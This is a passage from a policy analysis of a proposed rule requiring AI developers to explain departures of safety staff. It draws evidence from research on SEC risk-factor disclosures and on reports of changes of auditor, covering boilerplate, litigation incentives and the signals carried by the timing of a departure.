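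2. Sample. The regulator collects every filing from every developer the rule covers and scores the pooled text once a year for boilerplate, stickiness and specificity. The first year's boilerplate and specificity scores become the standard for later ones, while stickiness needs an earlier filing to compare with. Rising boilerplate or falling specificity prompts a close reading. Good scores earn no credit by themselves, since a company can add names and dates at no cost, or have a language model reword a stock answer.

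3. Outside check. The independent body contacts every leaver about six months after the departure, asks an open question and accepts more than one reason. Two people who have not seen the filing classify each answer, and then compare it with what the developer filed. The second opinion is worth paying for: Campion's two analysts agreed on the full set of reasons for only 70% of former employees. The body also keeps a record of lawsuits and public accounts that contradict a filing. The law will have to release leavers from any promise of confidentiality that would stop them from answering, and the body should publish only totals, held back for small companies where a total would identify someone.

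4. Failure threshold. The rule fails if, among the first ten leavers who tell the interviewers that they had safety reasons, five or fewer had filings that said so. The regulator publishes this threshold before the first filing arrives, together with what will follow, whether a rewritten question, a different person to answer it or repeal.

5. Date of review. If the covered developers together lose 25 safety staff a year, 56 departures take a little over two years, and the last interviews come six months later. A review three years after the start is therefore realistic. If the interviewers have found fewer than ten safety-motivated departures by then, the regulator should report that it cannot yet tell whether the rule works, and set one further date.

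## Diagnosing why required text becomes generic: company risk factors

If a review finds that exit filings are failing, the regulator will need to know why before it can rewrite the rule. The best evidence on causes comes from the risk factors section of American annual reports. Researchers have compared thousands of these sections from before and after the SEC made them compulsory, and have checked how judges and SEC staff treated the text. Their work suggests that the sections become generic because companies fear lawsuits, copy each other, and find it easier to add a warning than to remove one.

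### How two or three pages became fourteen

American companies used to write risk factors mostly when they offered shares to the public. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, describe two legal changes that spread the practice. In December 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which created a safe harbor that protects a company from liability for a forecast if the company also publishes "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the forecast wrong. These warnings were voluntary, but companies that feared lawsuits now had a good reason to write them. Ten years later the SEC made risk factors compulsory in the annual reports of most listed companies, with quarterly updates when the risks changed materially.

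The SEC asked companies to describe their risk factors in plain language and told them to avoid boilerplate about risks that any business might face. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, supported the rule as a commissioner at the time. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The risk factors section is now one of the longest in the average annual report, and he called it "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

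In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten the risk factor section by requiring a summary whenever it ran to more than fifteen pages. Atkins said that some companies may have cut their text to stay under the limit, but many more kept everything and added a summary. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) cites figures from Deloitte and the University of Southern California showing that the average section among S&P 500 companies grew from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024. The amendment made long sections slightly more work to produce but didn't change companies' reasons for wanting them.

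### Why vague warnings are safer in court

Hope and colleagues found that investors and analysts respond better to specific risk factors, so generic ones put companies at a disadvantage. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, reasoned that companies must also benefit from generic risk factors, and looked for that benefit in the courts.

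Suppose a company forecasts higher sales, misses the forecast, and its share price falls. Investors sue, alleging the forecast was misleading. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case under the safe harbor, and the judge examines the company's warnings. If they were adequate, the claim usually ends there, without inquiry into what the executives knew or believed. Otherwise, the case may go on to a costly search through the company's documents. Risk factors can therefore save a company a great deal of money even if no investor reads them.

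In principle, only substantive warnings count. The congressional report on the 1995 act states that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice", and Nelson and Pritchard cite case law against warnings that stay the same while the risks change. But the act never defined "meaningful", so judges have had to decide case by case what it means.

Cazier and colleagues read more than 500 judicial opinions, published between 1996 and 2015, on requests to dismiss such lawsuits. In over 80% of them, the judge explicitly ruled on whether the company's warnings were adequate. Their statistical test used 144 lawsuits from after the SEC's mandate, matched to 231 annual reports. They compared the length and specificity of each risk section with those of the company's most similar competitor, and controlled for size, share price volatility, industry, year and the region's courts.

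Judges were less likely to fault longer and less specific sections. Sections that shared more wording with the rest of their industry also did better, but that link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for specificity. Based on the official guidance, one would expect the opposite on all three points.

The opinions suggest why companies write generic risk factors. When judges found a section inadequate, they most often said the company had left out a material risk. A vague warning is harder to fault for that. A hypothetical chipmaker that warns of "a fire at our Dresden plant" has not mentioned floods or strikes, while a rival that warns of "events that could disrupt production" has arguably covered all three. A longer list is also harder to fault because it has fewer obvious gaps. Some judges also treated length as a sign of substance. One described Motorola's risk factors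 as "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages".

These results cover only investor lawsuits in which a judge ruled on the warnings. Companies that write vaguely may also differ from their competitors in ways the test missed. But lawyers and companies act as though the protection is real. Small listed companies need not include risk factors in their annual reports, but many do because the text may help them in litigation, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026). Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors are "like a free insurance policy", because investors cannot easily sue over a danger the company told them about.

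An exit filing would describe something that had already happened, so a safe harbor for forecasts would not protect it, and listing more reasons would add little protection. The developer would still be safer being vague, because "personal reasons" is hard to prove false, while its own emails might contradict a specific claim such as "she objected to the testing schedule."

### How the threat of lawsuits improved some disclosures

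Nelson and Pritchard found that the companies most likely to be sued generally wrote better risk factors, which suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't only make them worse. They compared annual reports from companies at high and low risk of securities fraud lawsuits between 1996 and 2010, a period that covers both the years when risk factors were voluntary and the first years of the mandate. For each report they measured the number of words, the similarity to the previous year's text, and how hard the text was to read.

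While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote more about their risks than low-risk companies did, revised the text more from year to year and used more readable language. Their risk factors were also more informative. When one of these companies wrote more than its circumstances would predict, its shares tended to be more volatile the following year, and this relationship was stronger than among low-risk companies.

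After the mandate, the low-risk companies wrote more about their risk factors, revised them more and made them easier to read. The high-risk companies still wrote significantly more, but Nelson and Pritchard no longer found a statistical difference in how well the two groups' risk factors predicted future risk.

These findings are compatible with those on court rulings because Nelson and Pritchard did not measure specificity. A company can rewrite a warning every year in short, plain sentences and still keep it vague. The threat of a lawsuit seems to encourage companies to disclose more and keep their text current, but discourage them from being precise.

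The mandate made the most difference to companies that previously had little reason to write anything useful. A voluntary scheme for explaining safety departures would probably fail to get useful accounts from similar companies. Developers that expected trouble if they kept quiet might explain themselves fully, but the others would have no reason to.

A mandate may also make disclosure more believable. Nelson and Pritchard describe a study by Cheng and colleagues (2013) of the SEC's 2008 decision to exempt companies worth less than $75 million from certain disclosures. Shares in the exempt companies that kept disclosing voluntarily became harder to trade, though less so than shares in those that stopped. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a legal duty commits a company to keep disclosing in a way that its own promise perhaps cannot. An AI developer that explained its departures voluntarily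 could likewise stop as soon as it had an awkward one to explain.

### Copying text that has already passed

Cazier and colleagues also studied the SEC's own reviews. They compared 1,607 annual reports whose risk factors drew a comment letter with about 32,000 that drew none. SEC staff were much less likely to question risk factors that closely resembled those of other companies in the same industry.

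This looks odd, because the most common complaint in the letters is lack of specificity. The likely explanation is that the staff ask for more detail only after a risk section catches their attention by being unusual. They review companies industry by industry, so they see many similar reports and probably form an idea of what a normal risk section looks like. A company that uses the same sentences as its competitors may therefore never be asked for more detail.

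Because judges follow precedent, they give companies a similar reason to copy. In a case against Fusion-io, a federal court accepted the company's warnings because they were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", an appeals court whose rulings it had to follow.

Accounting firms make copying easier. A director at one of the four largest told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors and uses it to help clients prepare their own. The firm also stores the SEC's comment letters, which lets it estimate how likely a client's text is to attract one. Cazier and colleagues cite McMullin (2016), which suggested that copying was rampant and that companies with the same auditor drove much of it.

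Some companies copy their peers' disclosures without asking whether the text applies to them. Atkins (July 2026) said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that he sometimes hears that companies will always include certain disclosures "simply because they appear in a peer's filings". He warned that this could lead to a "disclosure death spiral". His account is hearsay, but it fits the incentives that Cazier and colleagues measured.

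Companies in the same industry often face the same risks, so similar text does not prove copying. Cazier and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for how closely each company's share price moved with those of its industry and, in some tests, by comparing companies that wrote about the same topics. Their main results held. Copying is also not always harmful, as the efficiency gains in share offerings suggested. If a fall in the dollar affects two exporters in the same way, a reader loses little when both describe it in the same words.

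That defence is weaker for exit filings, because a developer does not need another company's words to explain why its own researcher left. It would still have reasons to borrow them, since only a few developers would have to file, their lawyers would read one another's filings, and the first filing a regulator accepted without questions would become the obvious model.

### Adding is easier than removing

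Risk factor sections have grown as part of a wider growth in annual reports. Dyer and colleagues found that the median annual report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. To find out where the extra text came from, they used a program that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to appear together. Of the 150 topics it found in 75,991 reports, three accounted for virtually all the growth: the current value of assets, internal financial controls, and risk factors.

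Text on each of the three topics grew sharply in the year that a new rule required it. This text also tended to change less from year to year than the rest of the report, and to be more generic and less specific. As these topics took up a larger share of the report, the average quality of its text fell.

Even companies to which the new rules were barely relevant wrote much more on the three topics, and their text was often especially heavy in boilerplate. They did somewhat better on asset values, where they seem to have used more judgement about what mattered. When a rule makes everyone write about a subject, companies with little to report tend to fill the space with stock text. An exit rule would often put developers in that position, because some researchers will leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

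Dyer and colleagues also found that litigation risk, business complexity and similar factors helped to explain why some companies' reports were longer or harder to read than others', but explained little of the change over time. Litigation risk therefore can't fully account for the trend. The safe harbor had existed since 1995, near the start of the period, whereas the SEC's mandate came in the middle. It seems that the mandate made every company write a risk factor section, and legal caution then influenced what they wrote.

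This also helps reconcile the findings of Dyer and colleagues with those of Nelson and Pritchard. The mandate could have improved the weakest risk sections while making annual reports as a whole more generic, because it added so much relatively generic text.

A new rule can explain a jump in length when it takes effect, but not why the section kept growing years later. One reason is that deleting a warning is riskier than keeping it. If a company removes a paragraph about floods and a flood then closes its factory, investors can ask why the paragraph disappeared, whereas nobody complains about a flood warning when no flood comes. *No More "Kitchen Sink"?* (2025) quotes Atkins as saying that risk-averse lawyers "dump the kitchen sink in".

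The SEC's staff have pushed in the same direction. Cazier and colleagues read a random sample of 200 comment letters about risk factors. The staff asked the company to add a risk in 57 of them and to remove one in only seven. They did tell companies to remove qualifying language in 40 letters. A company reading these letters would conclude that leaving a risk out was much more dangerous than including one too many.

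Some investors think the extra length is justified. The US Impact Investing Alliance told the SEC that companies face more material risks than they used to, and that unwieldy sections should be fixed with more specific text rather than a narrower rule. The point is reasonable, but new risks alone would not explain why companies with little to report also added so much text.

Exit filings would be less prone to this kind of growth because each would cover a new departure, so a developer could not just add a paragraph to last year's version. The form could still gain questions over time, as disclosure mandates tend to grow.

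### What generic risk factors can still reveal

Several studies have found that risk factors reflect real differences between companies, despite the stock text. Nelson and Pritchard describe one by Campbell and colleagues (2014), who counted the words and certain keywords in risk sections from 2005 to 2008. Companies with longer sections went on to have more volatile share prices, and their shares moved more strongly with the market. Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences containing risk-related words in annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When that number rose, trading increased and share prices became more volatile around the time of filing. Cazier and colleagues cite Gaulin (2017), who found that risk factors can predict particular misfortunes at individual companies.

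These patterns would be hard to explain if companies all pasted in the same text regardless of their circumstances. The findings do not show that investors learned about the risks from the text, since a company with an obviously risky business will write a long section about dangers investors already know. But the reactions around the filing date suggest at least some of the information was new.

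A section can be almost entirely boilerplate and still be informative, because companies choose which stock sentences to include. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies depend on a single supplier, and the sentence "We depend on a limited number of suppliers" appears in the reports of 160 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800. All 240 companies word it identically, so it would score as pure boilerplate, and it contains no names or numbers. Yet a reader who finds it in a company's report should raise the probability that the company depends on a single supplier from 20% to 67% (160 ÷ 240).

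Now suppose that lawyers advise every company to include the sentence to be safe, and it appears in the reports of all 200 dependent companies and 720 of the others. A reader who finds it should now put the probability that the company is dependent at only 22% (200 ÷ 920), hardly higher than before opening the report. The wording is the same, but the sentence has lost nearly all its value because companies it doesn't apply to now use it.

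| Invented case | Dependent companies using the sentence | Other companies using it | Chance that a company using it is dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies include it mostly when it applies | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |
| Nearly everyone includes it to be safe | 200 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 22% |

The same reasoning applies to length. If companies include only the warnings that apply to them, a company with forty stock warnings probably faces more dangers than one with ten, so even a simple word count can predict volatility. The count should become less informative as companies pad their lists. Cazier and colleagues cite Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2018), who found that the market's reaction to unexpected risk disclosures had weakened in recent years. Padding may be one cause, but investors may also have found other ways to learn about the risks.

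An exit filing could be informative in the same way. "Left after a disagreement about safety" would be useful even if every developer used the same words, as long as they used them only when they were true.

### The SEC's search for a remedy

In January 2026 the SEC began asking for comments on Regulation S-K, the rules that include the risk factor requirement. Atkins said in his February speech that the right reform depends on what risk factors are for. If they are a way for managers to inform investors, the SEC or each company could publish a separate list of general risks, such as new laws, geopolitical trouble and natural disasters. Companies could then refer to the list and describe their own risks in the annual report. If risk factors are mainly a defence against lawsuits, the SEC could offer a new safe harbor, so that a company would not be liable for failing to warn about the effects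 of publicised events that were likely to affect most companies.

The shared list would make generic warnings unnecessary as information, but companies would still want them as legal protection. Corporate Compliance Insights objected that companies often rely on detailed risk factors to defend themselves against fraud claims and may fear that shorter ones would weaken that defence. CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, agreed that boilerplate written out of fear of litigation does not help investors, but it opposed replacing company-specific text with a general list. Such a list would cover the risk of war, for example, but would not show which companies have factories near the fighting. Norges Bank Investment Management pointed out that even when a danger is common to many industries, investors want to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do.

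The proposed safe harbor, which the US Chamber of Commerce supports, would address the motive for generic text more directly. Jasmine Wang of the University of Virginia told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and to litigation "have to basically go hand-in-hand". Several investors want to keep the threat of lawsuits, and the New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability".

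The research partly supports both sides. Companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote fuller and more current risk factors when disclosure was voluntary, as the investors' argument would predict. But judges were more lenient towards vague text, as the companies' argument would predict. A safe harbor limited to widely known events might reduce the padding while leaving companies liable for hiding their own problems. Some other proposals go much further, including one from the law firm Jones Day to treat a company's decision not to mention a risk as a matter of opinion. Investors would then have to prove that managers did not believe what they had said or had omitted facts. A similar rule for exit filings would protect a developer that had simply decided a dispute was not worth mentioning.

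By July the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters, and Atkins was considering another idea from them, a "materiality overlay", which would let companies omit anything Regulation S-K requires if it is immaterial to investors. He conceded that it would shorten filings only if companies used their discretion, and said that the SEC "cannot force companies to take advantage of such conditions". An overlay would also suit exit filings badly, because a company that wanted to conceal a dispute could omit it by deciding that it was immaterial.

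The SEC does not appear to have formally proposed the shared list or the new safe harbor by early December 2026. Its November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would not amend the risk factor rule. In a preview of the autumn's rulemaking, the law firm Hunton expected a broader disclosure proposal that might cover risk factors.

A proposal from May 2026 would reduce the number of companies that have to write risk factors. According to Gibson Dunn, it would exempt companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2 billion, and the exempt category would include 80.7% of the companies that file with the SEC. The large companies still subject to the full rules would account for about 93.5% of the value of all publicly held shares. Newly listed companies would be exempt for five years regardless of size, so even Anthropic could leave risk factors out of its annual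 reports until about the end of 2031.

Adopting the SEC's proposal would also be a good test of why generic text persists, because thousands of companies could then delete their risk factors. If most did, the mandate had probably kept the text in place. If most kept publishing the same warnings, as many exempt small companies already do, fear of lawsuits would be the likelier reason, and rewriting the SEC's requirement would do little to change what companies write.

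## Asking the company: reports on changes of auditor in the United States

A listed company that changes its auditor must report the change in its own words within four business days, much as a developer would report a departure in an exit filing. Unlike risk factors, which describe things that may never happen, these reports describe an event that has already taken place. Researchers can also check them against later events, because a company that parted with its auditor over bad accounts may eventually have to correct them. They have found that what companies write about disputes predicts very little, and that the date of the change and the word "resigned" predict much more.

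### Why the SEC asks

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they follow accepted accounting principles. Investors rely on that opinion because the auditor is supposed to be independent, yet the company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it at any time. *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) describes how a company can exploit this through opinion shopping. If its auditor objects to how it recorded a transaction, the company can look for another firm that will accept it. Broadview Financial Corporation, which the SEC accused of overstating its revenue and income by about $4 million, had tried four of the eight largest accounting firms, besides its own auditor, before it found one that agreed with its figures.

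Many companies have innocent reasons for changing auditors, such as saving money, getting a fresh view of their finances or not getting on with the old auditor. But a company with something to hide can give the same reasons. About 70% of companies that changed auditors in 1984 cited lower fees and better service. Of the companies that switched between 1981 and 1984, 19% had recently received some form of qualified opinion, which means that the auditor had reservations about the accounts, but none of these companies gave that as the reason for switching.

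### What the company must report

Item 4.01 of Form 8-K creates the duty to report, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K sets out the contents. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) lists what a company must disclose about the auditor that is leaving:

- Who ended the engagement, and when. The company must specifically state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or lost the job.
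- Whether the board or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision.
- Whether the auditor's report for either of the last two fiscal years contained an adverse opinion, refused to give an opinion or carried a qualification, such as doubt that the company could stay in business.
- Whether the company and the auditor had any disagreement of a defined kind in the last two fiscal years or since, and on what subject. The company must include disagreements that they settled.
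- Whether there were any "reportable events", which are warnings from the auditor that did not lead to a disagreement.

*Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007), a version of Item 304 for small companies in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists these warnings. The auditor may have told the company that it lacked the internal controls needed for reliable accounts, or that the auditor could no longer rely on what management said. The auditor may also have said that it needed to widen the audit significantly, or that it had found information that might undermine past or future accounts.

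The company must also name the new auditor. If it consulted that firm beforehand about how to account for a particular transaction or what opinion the firm might give, and the advice influenced its decision, it must describe the issue and the firm's views. Finally, it must ask the old auditor for a response letter and file it.

Item 304 also requires a later disclosure if the company disagreed with its old auditor and then accounts for a similar, material transaction in a way that auditor would have rejected. The company must state how the old auditor's method would have changed the accounts. PLI's *The Mysteries of Form 10-K Item 9 and Reporting Auditor Changes*, a guide from a legal training organisation, describes this as close to "confessing to opinion shopping". It is the most revealing question in the rule, but a company that recognises no disagreement or reportable event never has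 to answer it.

### The rule does not ask for the reason

None of these items requires the company to state why it changed auditors. In a draft report published in the Federal Register (2008), a US Treasury advisory committee noted that the SEC's rules require no reason in the vast majority of cases. More than 1,300 public companies changed auditors in 2006, and about 70% gave no reason. The SEC's staff made this less clear in guidance (SEC, 2008) that describes the response letter as covering the company's statements "concerning the reasons for the change", although the rule requires no such statements.

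The committee wanted every company to explain in plain English why it changed auditors, to disclose whether its audit committee agreed with the explanation, and to ask the old auditor whether it was accurate. Two accounting firms objected. Ernst & Young predicted "boilerplate disclosure that is of little benefit to investors" and suggested a longer list of objective criteria instead. The explanations that companies gave in 1984 make that prediction plausible. BDO Seidman said that an auditor has no basis for confirming why management dismissed it. The committee kept the proposal in its final recommendations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing advisory committee approves recommendations*, but the SEC's 2017 manual contains no such requirement.

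The evidence on these reports therefore concerns how companies answer a narrow question about disputes. It is only indirect evidence of how they would explain why someone left, as an exit filing would require.

### One filing, phrase by phrase

A report from 2008, which PLI quotes in part, shows the usual style. The company had just hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

| Words in the filing | What they answer |
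|---|---|
| "on September 8, 2008" | When the new auditor started |
| "the Audit Committee engaged PricewaterhouseCoopers" | Who the new auditor is, and which part of the board chose it |
| "the two fiscal years ended December 31, 2007 and 2006" | The period that the rule covers |
| "the subsequent interim periods" | The part of 2008 before the change |
| "did not consult with PwC regarding any of the matters or events" | Whether the company had sought PwC's view in advance |

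In the last phrase, the company denies opinion shopping, but few investors would recognise the denial. It identifies the "matters or events" only by their paragraph numbers in Item 304, so readers have to look up the rule to find out what the company is denying.

Companies usually deny disagreements by putting the rule's own words in the negative. An invented example is "We had no disagreements with Harlow & Finch on accounting principles or practices, financial statement disclosure, or auditing scope or procedure." The law firm Cooley encourages this in its checklist *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, which advises companies to use "Item 304 lingo" and tells them they can reuse the text in later documents for shareholders. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) quotes research by Calderon and colleagues (2011) that found companies took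 a "check-the-box approach" and gave little or no insight into why they had changed auditors.

The definition of a disagreement lets companies with serious disputes use the same denial as other companies. As with the warning about a limited number of suppliers, identical wording would do no harm if only the companies it suited used it.

### How a company can truthfully report no disagreement

A dispute counts as a disagreement only if it meets three conditions. It must concern accounting, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. It must be serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned the subject in its report if the dispute had not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. And it must have reached someone with authority in the accounting firm, such as the partner in charge, although a spoken objection from that person is generally enough.

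Suppose an auditor begins to suspect in November that a company recorded a large sale too early. The audit partner asks for the contract, and the finance director promises to find it. The partner has not yet decided that the figure is wrong, or told the company that the matter might affect its accounts. Relations become tense, and in December the company dismisses the auditor. The company can truthfully report no disagreements, because the auditor never took a position, and no reportable events, because the auditor never gave a formal warning.

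According to Rietberg, the SEC worried in 1985 that companies and accounting firms were reading "disagreements" too narrowly, and it later adopted a version of the broader disclosure rules it had proposed.

A company can also disclose a disagreement but deny that it led to the auditor's dismissal. In January 2012 Suffolk Bancorp dismissed its auditor, Grant Thornton, after the financial year had ended but before the firm had issued its audit report. According to Kim, Mande and Son (2023), in *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork*, the bank reported a disagreement over how management calculated part of the allowance for bad loans, but stated that this was not why it had dismissed the firm. That may have been true, but investors had no way to check, and BDO Seidman's objection suggests that Grant Thornton might not have known either.

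### What the reports failed to predict

In *Opaque Auditor Dismissal Disclosures* (2021), Jeffrey Burks of the University of Notre Dame and Jennifer Stevens of Ohio University tested the reports. They concentrated on dismissals, which are far more common than resignations and harder to interpret. For about 1,400 dismissals, they checked whether the company later restated its accounts, meaning it revised published figures to correct an error (Roddel, 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*). They compared two possible warning signs, which were any disagreement or other auditor concern the company had disclosed and the point in the financial year at which it dismissed the auditor.

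The disclosures did not systematically predict restatements, but the date of the dismissal was a much better predictor. A later restatement was roughly 40% more likely when a company dismissed its auditor in the third or fourth quarter, or during the audit work after the year-end. If 10 in every 100 companies that dismissed their auditor early in the year went on to restate, the figure for late dismissals would be about 14. Yet companies were no more likely to disclose a dispute when the dismissal came late.

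The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, also covers material weaknesses (serious flaws in a company's financial controls) and delistings (removals from a stock exchange). Both also generally became more likely as the year went on. The timing pattern remained strong after Burks and Stevens accounted for the problems companies had disclosed. Those problems added nothing to predictions of restatements or delistings. The abstract does not make the same claim about material weaknesses, so the disclosures may have helped predict those.

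An earlier draft reported larger effects. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the draft covered 3,976 dismissals from fiscal years 2001 to 2012 and found that late ones roughly doubled the odds of a restatement within two years and more than quadrupled the odds of a material weakness. The effect on restatements looks much smaller in the published paper, so its direction is more certain than its size.

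Burks thinks the disclosures failed because companies made them so rarely and inconsistently. Their rarity also weakens the test. Suppose that 5% of the 1,400 companies, or 70, disclosed a problem, and that one in ten of all the companies later restated. About seven of the 70 would restate if the disclosures meant nothing, and about ten if companies that disclosed a problem were 40% more likely to restate. A sample that small can't reliably distinguish seven from ten, so the disclosures may contain information that the study couldn't detect. Even so, a warning that so few companies give would be of little practical use.

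### Why the date is informative

Companies usually settle on an auditor soon after they file their annual report, so that the auditor can review the first quarter's figures and shareholders can vote on the appointment. Dismissals are most common in the 30 days after that filing. A company that dismisses its auditor in October is reversing a decision it made only months earlier. It already knew the auditor's fee and the quality of its work, so Burks suspects that a dispute over the accounts led to the dismissal.

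Another explanation is that an auditor that arrives late has less time to learn the business and may miss errors that the company later has to correct. Pacheco-Paredes, Rama and Wheatley, in *The Timing of Auditor Hiring*, found that changes closer to the year-end went with longer reporting delays and lower audit quality. They also found that the timing was associated with the appointment of new executives, who may prefer a different firm. If these were the main causes, readers could infer little from the date about why the old auditor left. Burks and Stevens considered the problems of a late handover and concluded that undisclosed conflict with the old auditor fitted their results better.

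Other studies divide the year differently and find a similar pattern. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* treats a change as planned if it comes after the audit report but before the shareholders' meeting, and as abrupt at any other time. Among changes from 2003 to 2014, abrupt ones were more closely linked to signs of risk at the company and more likely to be resignations.

Kim and colleagues looked at auditor changes in the most suspicious period, between the end of the financial year and the audit report. A change at that point means the auditor leaves before finishing its work on the annual accounts. These made up about 10% of all auditor changes from 2003 to 2017. The companies were riskier than others that changed auditors, and in their first year with the new firm they were more likely to announce a restatement or receive a warning that they might not survive.

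They also disclosed fewer adverse events than companies that changed auditors in the fourth quarter, which in turn disclosed fewer than those that changed earlier, so the riskiest companies reported the fewest problems. This may help explain why the disclosures in Burks and Stevens' sample predicted so little. If the companies with the worst problems stay silent, many of those that report a dispute may be candid companies with fairly minor problems.

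Even the bare fact of a change is informative. The PCAOB (2025), the board that oversees American auditors, examined companies that had to make major restatements between 2005 and 2024. On average, 29% had reported a change of auditor in the year before, compared with 11% of companies generally. By Bayes' rule, a company that changes auditors is about 2.6 times as likely as the average company to have a major restatement in the following year (29 ÷ 11). Part of the difference may be because new auditors find old mistakes.

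### "Resigned" and "dismissed"

An auditor that resigns gives up its fees, so it has little reason to leave a client that is healthy and unlikely to get it sued. Investors therefore treat a resignation as a bad sign. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* cites Wells and Loudder (1997), who found that share prices fell after resignations but not after auditor changes in general. A company would rather not describe a change of auditor as a resignation, so when it does, the auditor has probably insisted on leaving.

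Companies report most changes of auditor as dismissals, but in some of these the company expected the auditor to resign and dismissed it first. Some correctly reported resignations, meanwhile, are amicable and come with plenty of notice. So a reported resignation is a useful warning, but readers can take little reassurance from a reported dismissal. Burks and Stevens found in their draft that dismissals from the third quarter onwards carried a risk of restatement close to that of resignations, as one would expect if many of them were forced.

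Investors can get a further clue from how many reports the company files. Until the mid-1970s a company had to report a change only when it hired a new auditor, so it could delay bad news by delaying the appointment. The SEC then also required a report when the old auditor left. A company can report both events together if it has a replacement ready, but otherwise it has to file twice.

Lynch (2008), as reported in the same paper, measured share price movements that the market didn't explain. On this measure, prices fell by an average of 2.28% when a company announced an auditor's departure without naming a successor, and recovered only slightly when it named one. The fall was 2.86% after a resignation and 1.06% after a dismissal. There was no significant reaction when a single report covered both the departure and the new appointment. In the paper's own tests, manipulated accounts and bankruptcy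 were most likely when the auditor had resigned and the company had filed two reports.

There is much less evidence on how investors react to a disclosed disagreement or reportable event. An early test of the SEC's 1978 disclosure rules found signs that share prices fell around a change of auditor, but its results did not support requiring companies to describe their disagreements. Burks and Stevens' draft found that prices kept drifting after the mandatory disclosures, which suggests investors were slow to absorb the news. Kim and colleagues found larger price falls when the change came during the audit, even though those companies disclosed fewer problems. Investors seem to react mainly to the circumstances of the change, perhaps because companies disclose so few disputes.

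### The auditor's letter

The response letter gives the departing auditor a chance to contradict the company. The company must show the auditor its disclosures no later than the day it files them, and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. Under the 2007 text, if the letter is not ready in time, it should follow within ten business days, and the company must file it within two business days of receiving it. The auditor can send an interim letter first. If the auditor refuses to write a letter, the company must disclose that.

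Nobody appears to have published a count of how often these letters contradict the company, so their value is uncertain. The data for a count are in Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes Database*, which covers changes since 2000 and records whether the auditor agreed with the company's disclosure.

Auditors probably seldom contradict the company in their letters. They want a reputation for keeping clients' secrets, and *CFO* reports that they typically say little about a client's problems even after the client has fired them. The letter also covers only what the company has written, so if the company gives no reason for the change, the auditor has no stated reason to dispute. And if the company truthfully denies any disagreement of the defined kind, the auditor can truthfully agree, even after a bitter argument.

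A low count would not prove that the letters are useless, because a company may decide not to lie if it knows its auditor will read the report and answer it in public. The letter could therefore deter false statements but do nothing about omissions.

### Which parts would keep their value in an exit filing

The date remained the most informative item in the auditor reports, partly because a company can't reword it. It is informative only because auditor appointments follow a known calendar. Departures from an AI developer have no such calendar, but their timing can still be informative. An employee who leaves for an ordinary job has good reason to wait for the next batch of shares to vest, whereas Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his did. Several departures in the weeks before a model's release would also be worth asking about. To notice either pattern, a regulator would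 need the vesting and release dates as well as the departure date.

Companies may change when they dismiss auditors once they know that outsiders are watching the timing. CFO reported Burks' advice that finance chiefs with legitimate reasons for dismissing an auditor should act before the end of the second quarter. Companies with something to hide can follow the same advice, although a dispute that begins during the year-end audit is hard to anticipate in April. An AI developer can control the timing more easily, since it can agree with a researcher on a leaving date after a model's release.

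The label would be less informative for employees than for auditors, who rarely resign. "Resigned" would cover both a researcher who left in protest and one who left to move abroad. "Dismissed" might be more informative, though a developer could avoid it by persuading the person to resign. A fixed choice of terms would still be better than free text, because it would stop the developer from writing that the two sides had "parted ways", one of the phrases that Cooley warns against.

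A response letter might work better for a researcher than for an auditor, because a researcher who resigns knows the reason and can confirm or correct the company's account, while a dismissed auditor may not know why the client dismissed it. The letter would have to cover the reason for leaving and anything important that the company omitted, or it would have the same weakness as the auditor's letter. Researchers who disagreed with the company's account would also need protection, because they may depend financially on the developer's shares, whereas an accounting firm has income from other clients.

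The company's account of disputes did worst, and the SEC's definition of a dispute would suit AI developers even less. It measures how serious a dispute was by its bearing on the report the auditor signs, and many safety researchers sign nothing comparable. Asking whether they would have refused to approve a model would miss a complaint like Jan Leike's about computing power.

Asking a company again may produce more information than redefining the term. In 2010 SEC staff used a comment letter to ask Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor. Roddel reports that the company replied at length, claiming that the auditor had misrepresented its own expertise, lacked "the work ethic that the company felt was needed" and assigned it a main contact who was still a student. Burks suggests that the SEC and the PCAOB should ask such questions regularly.

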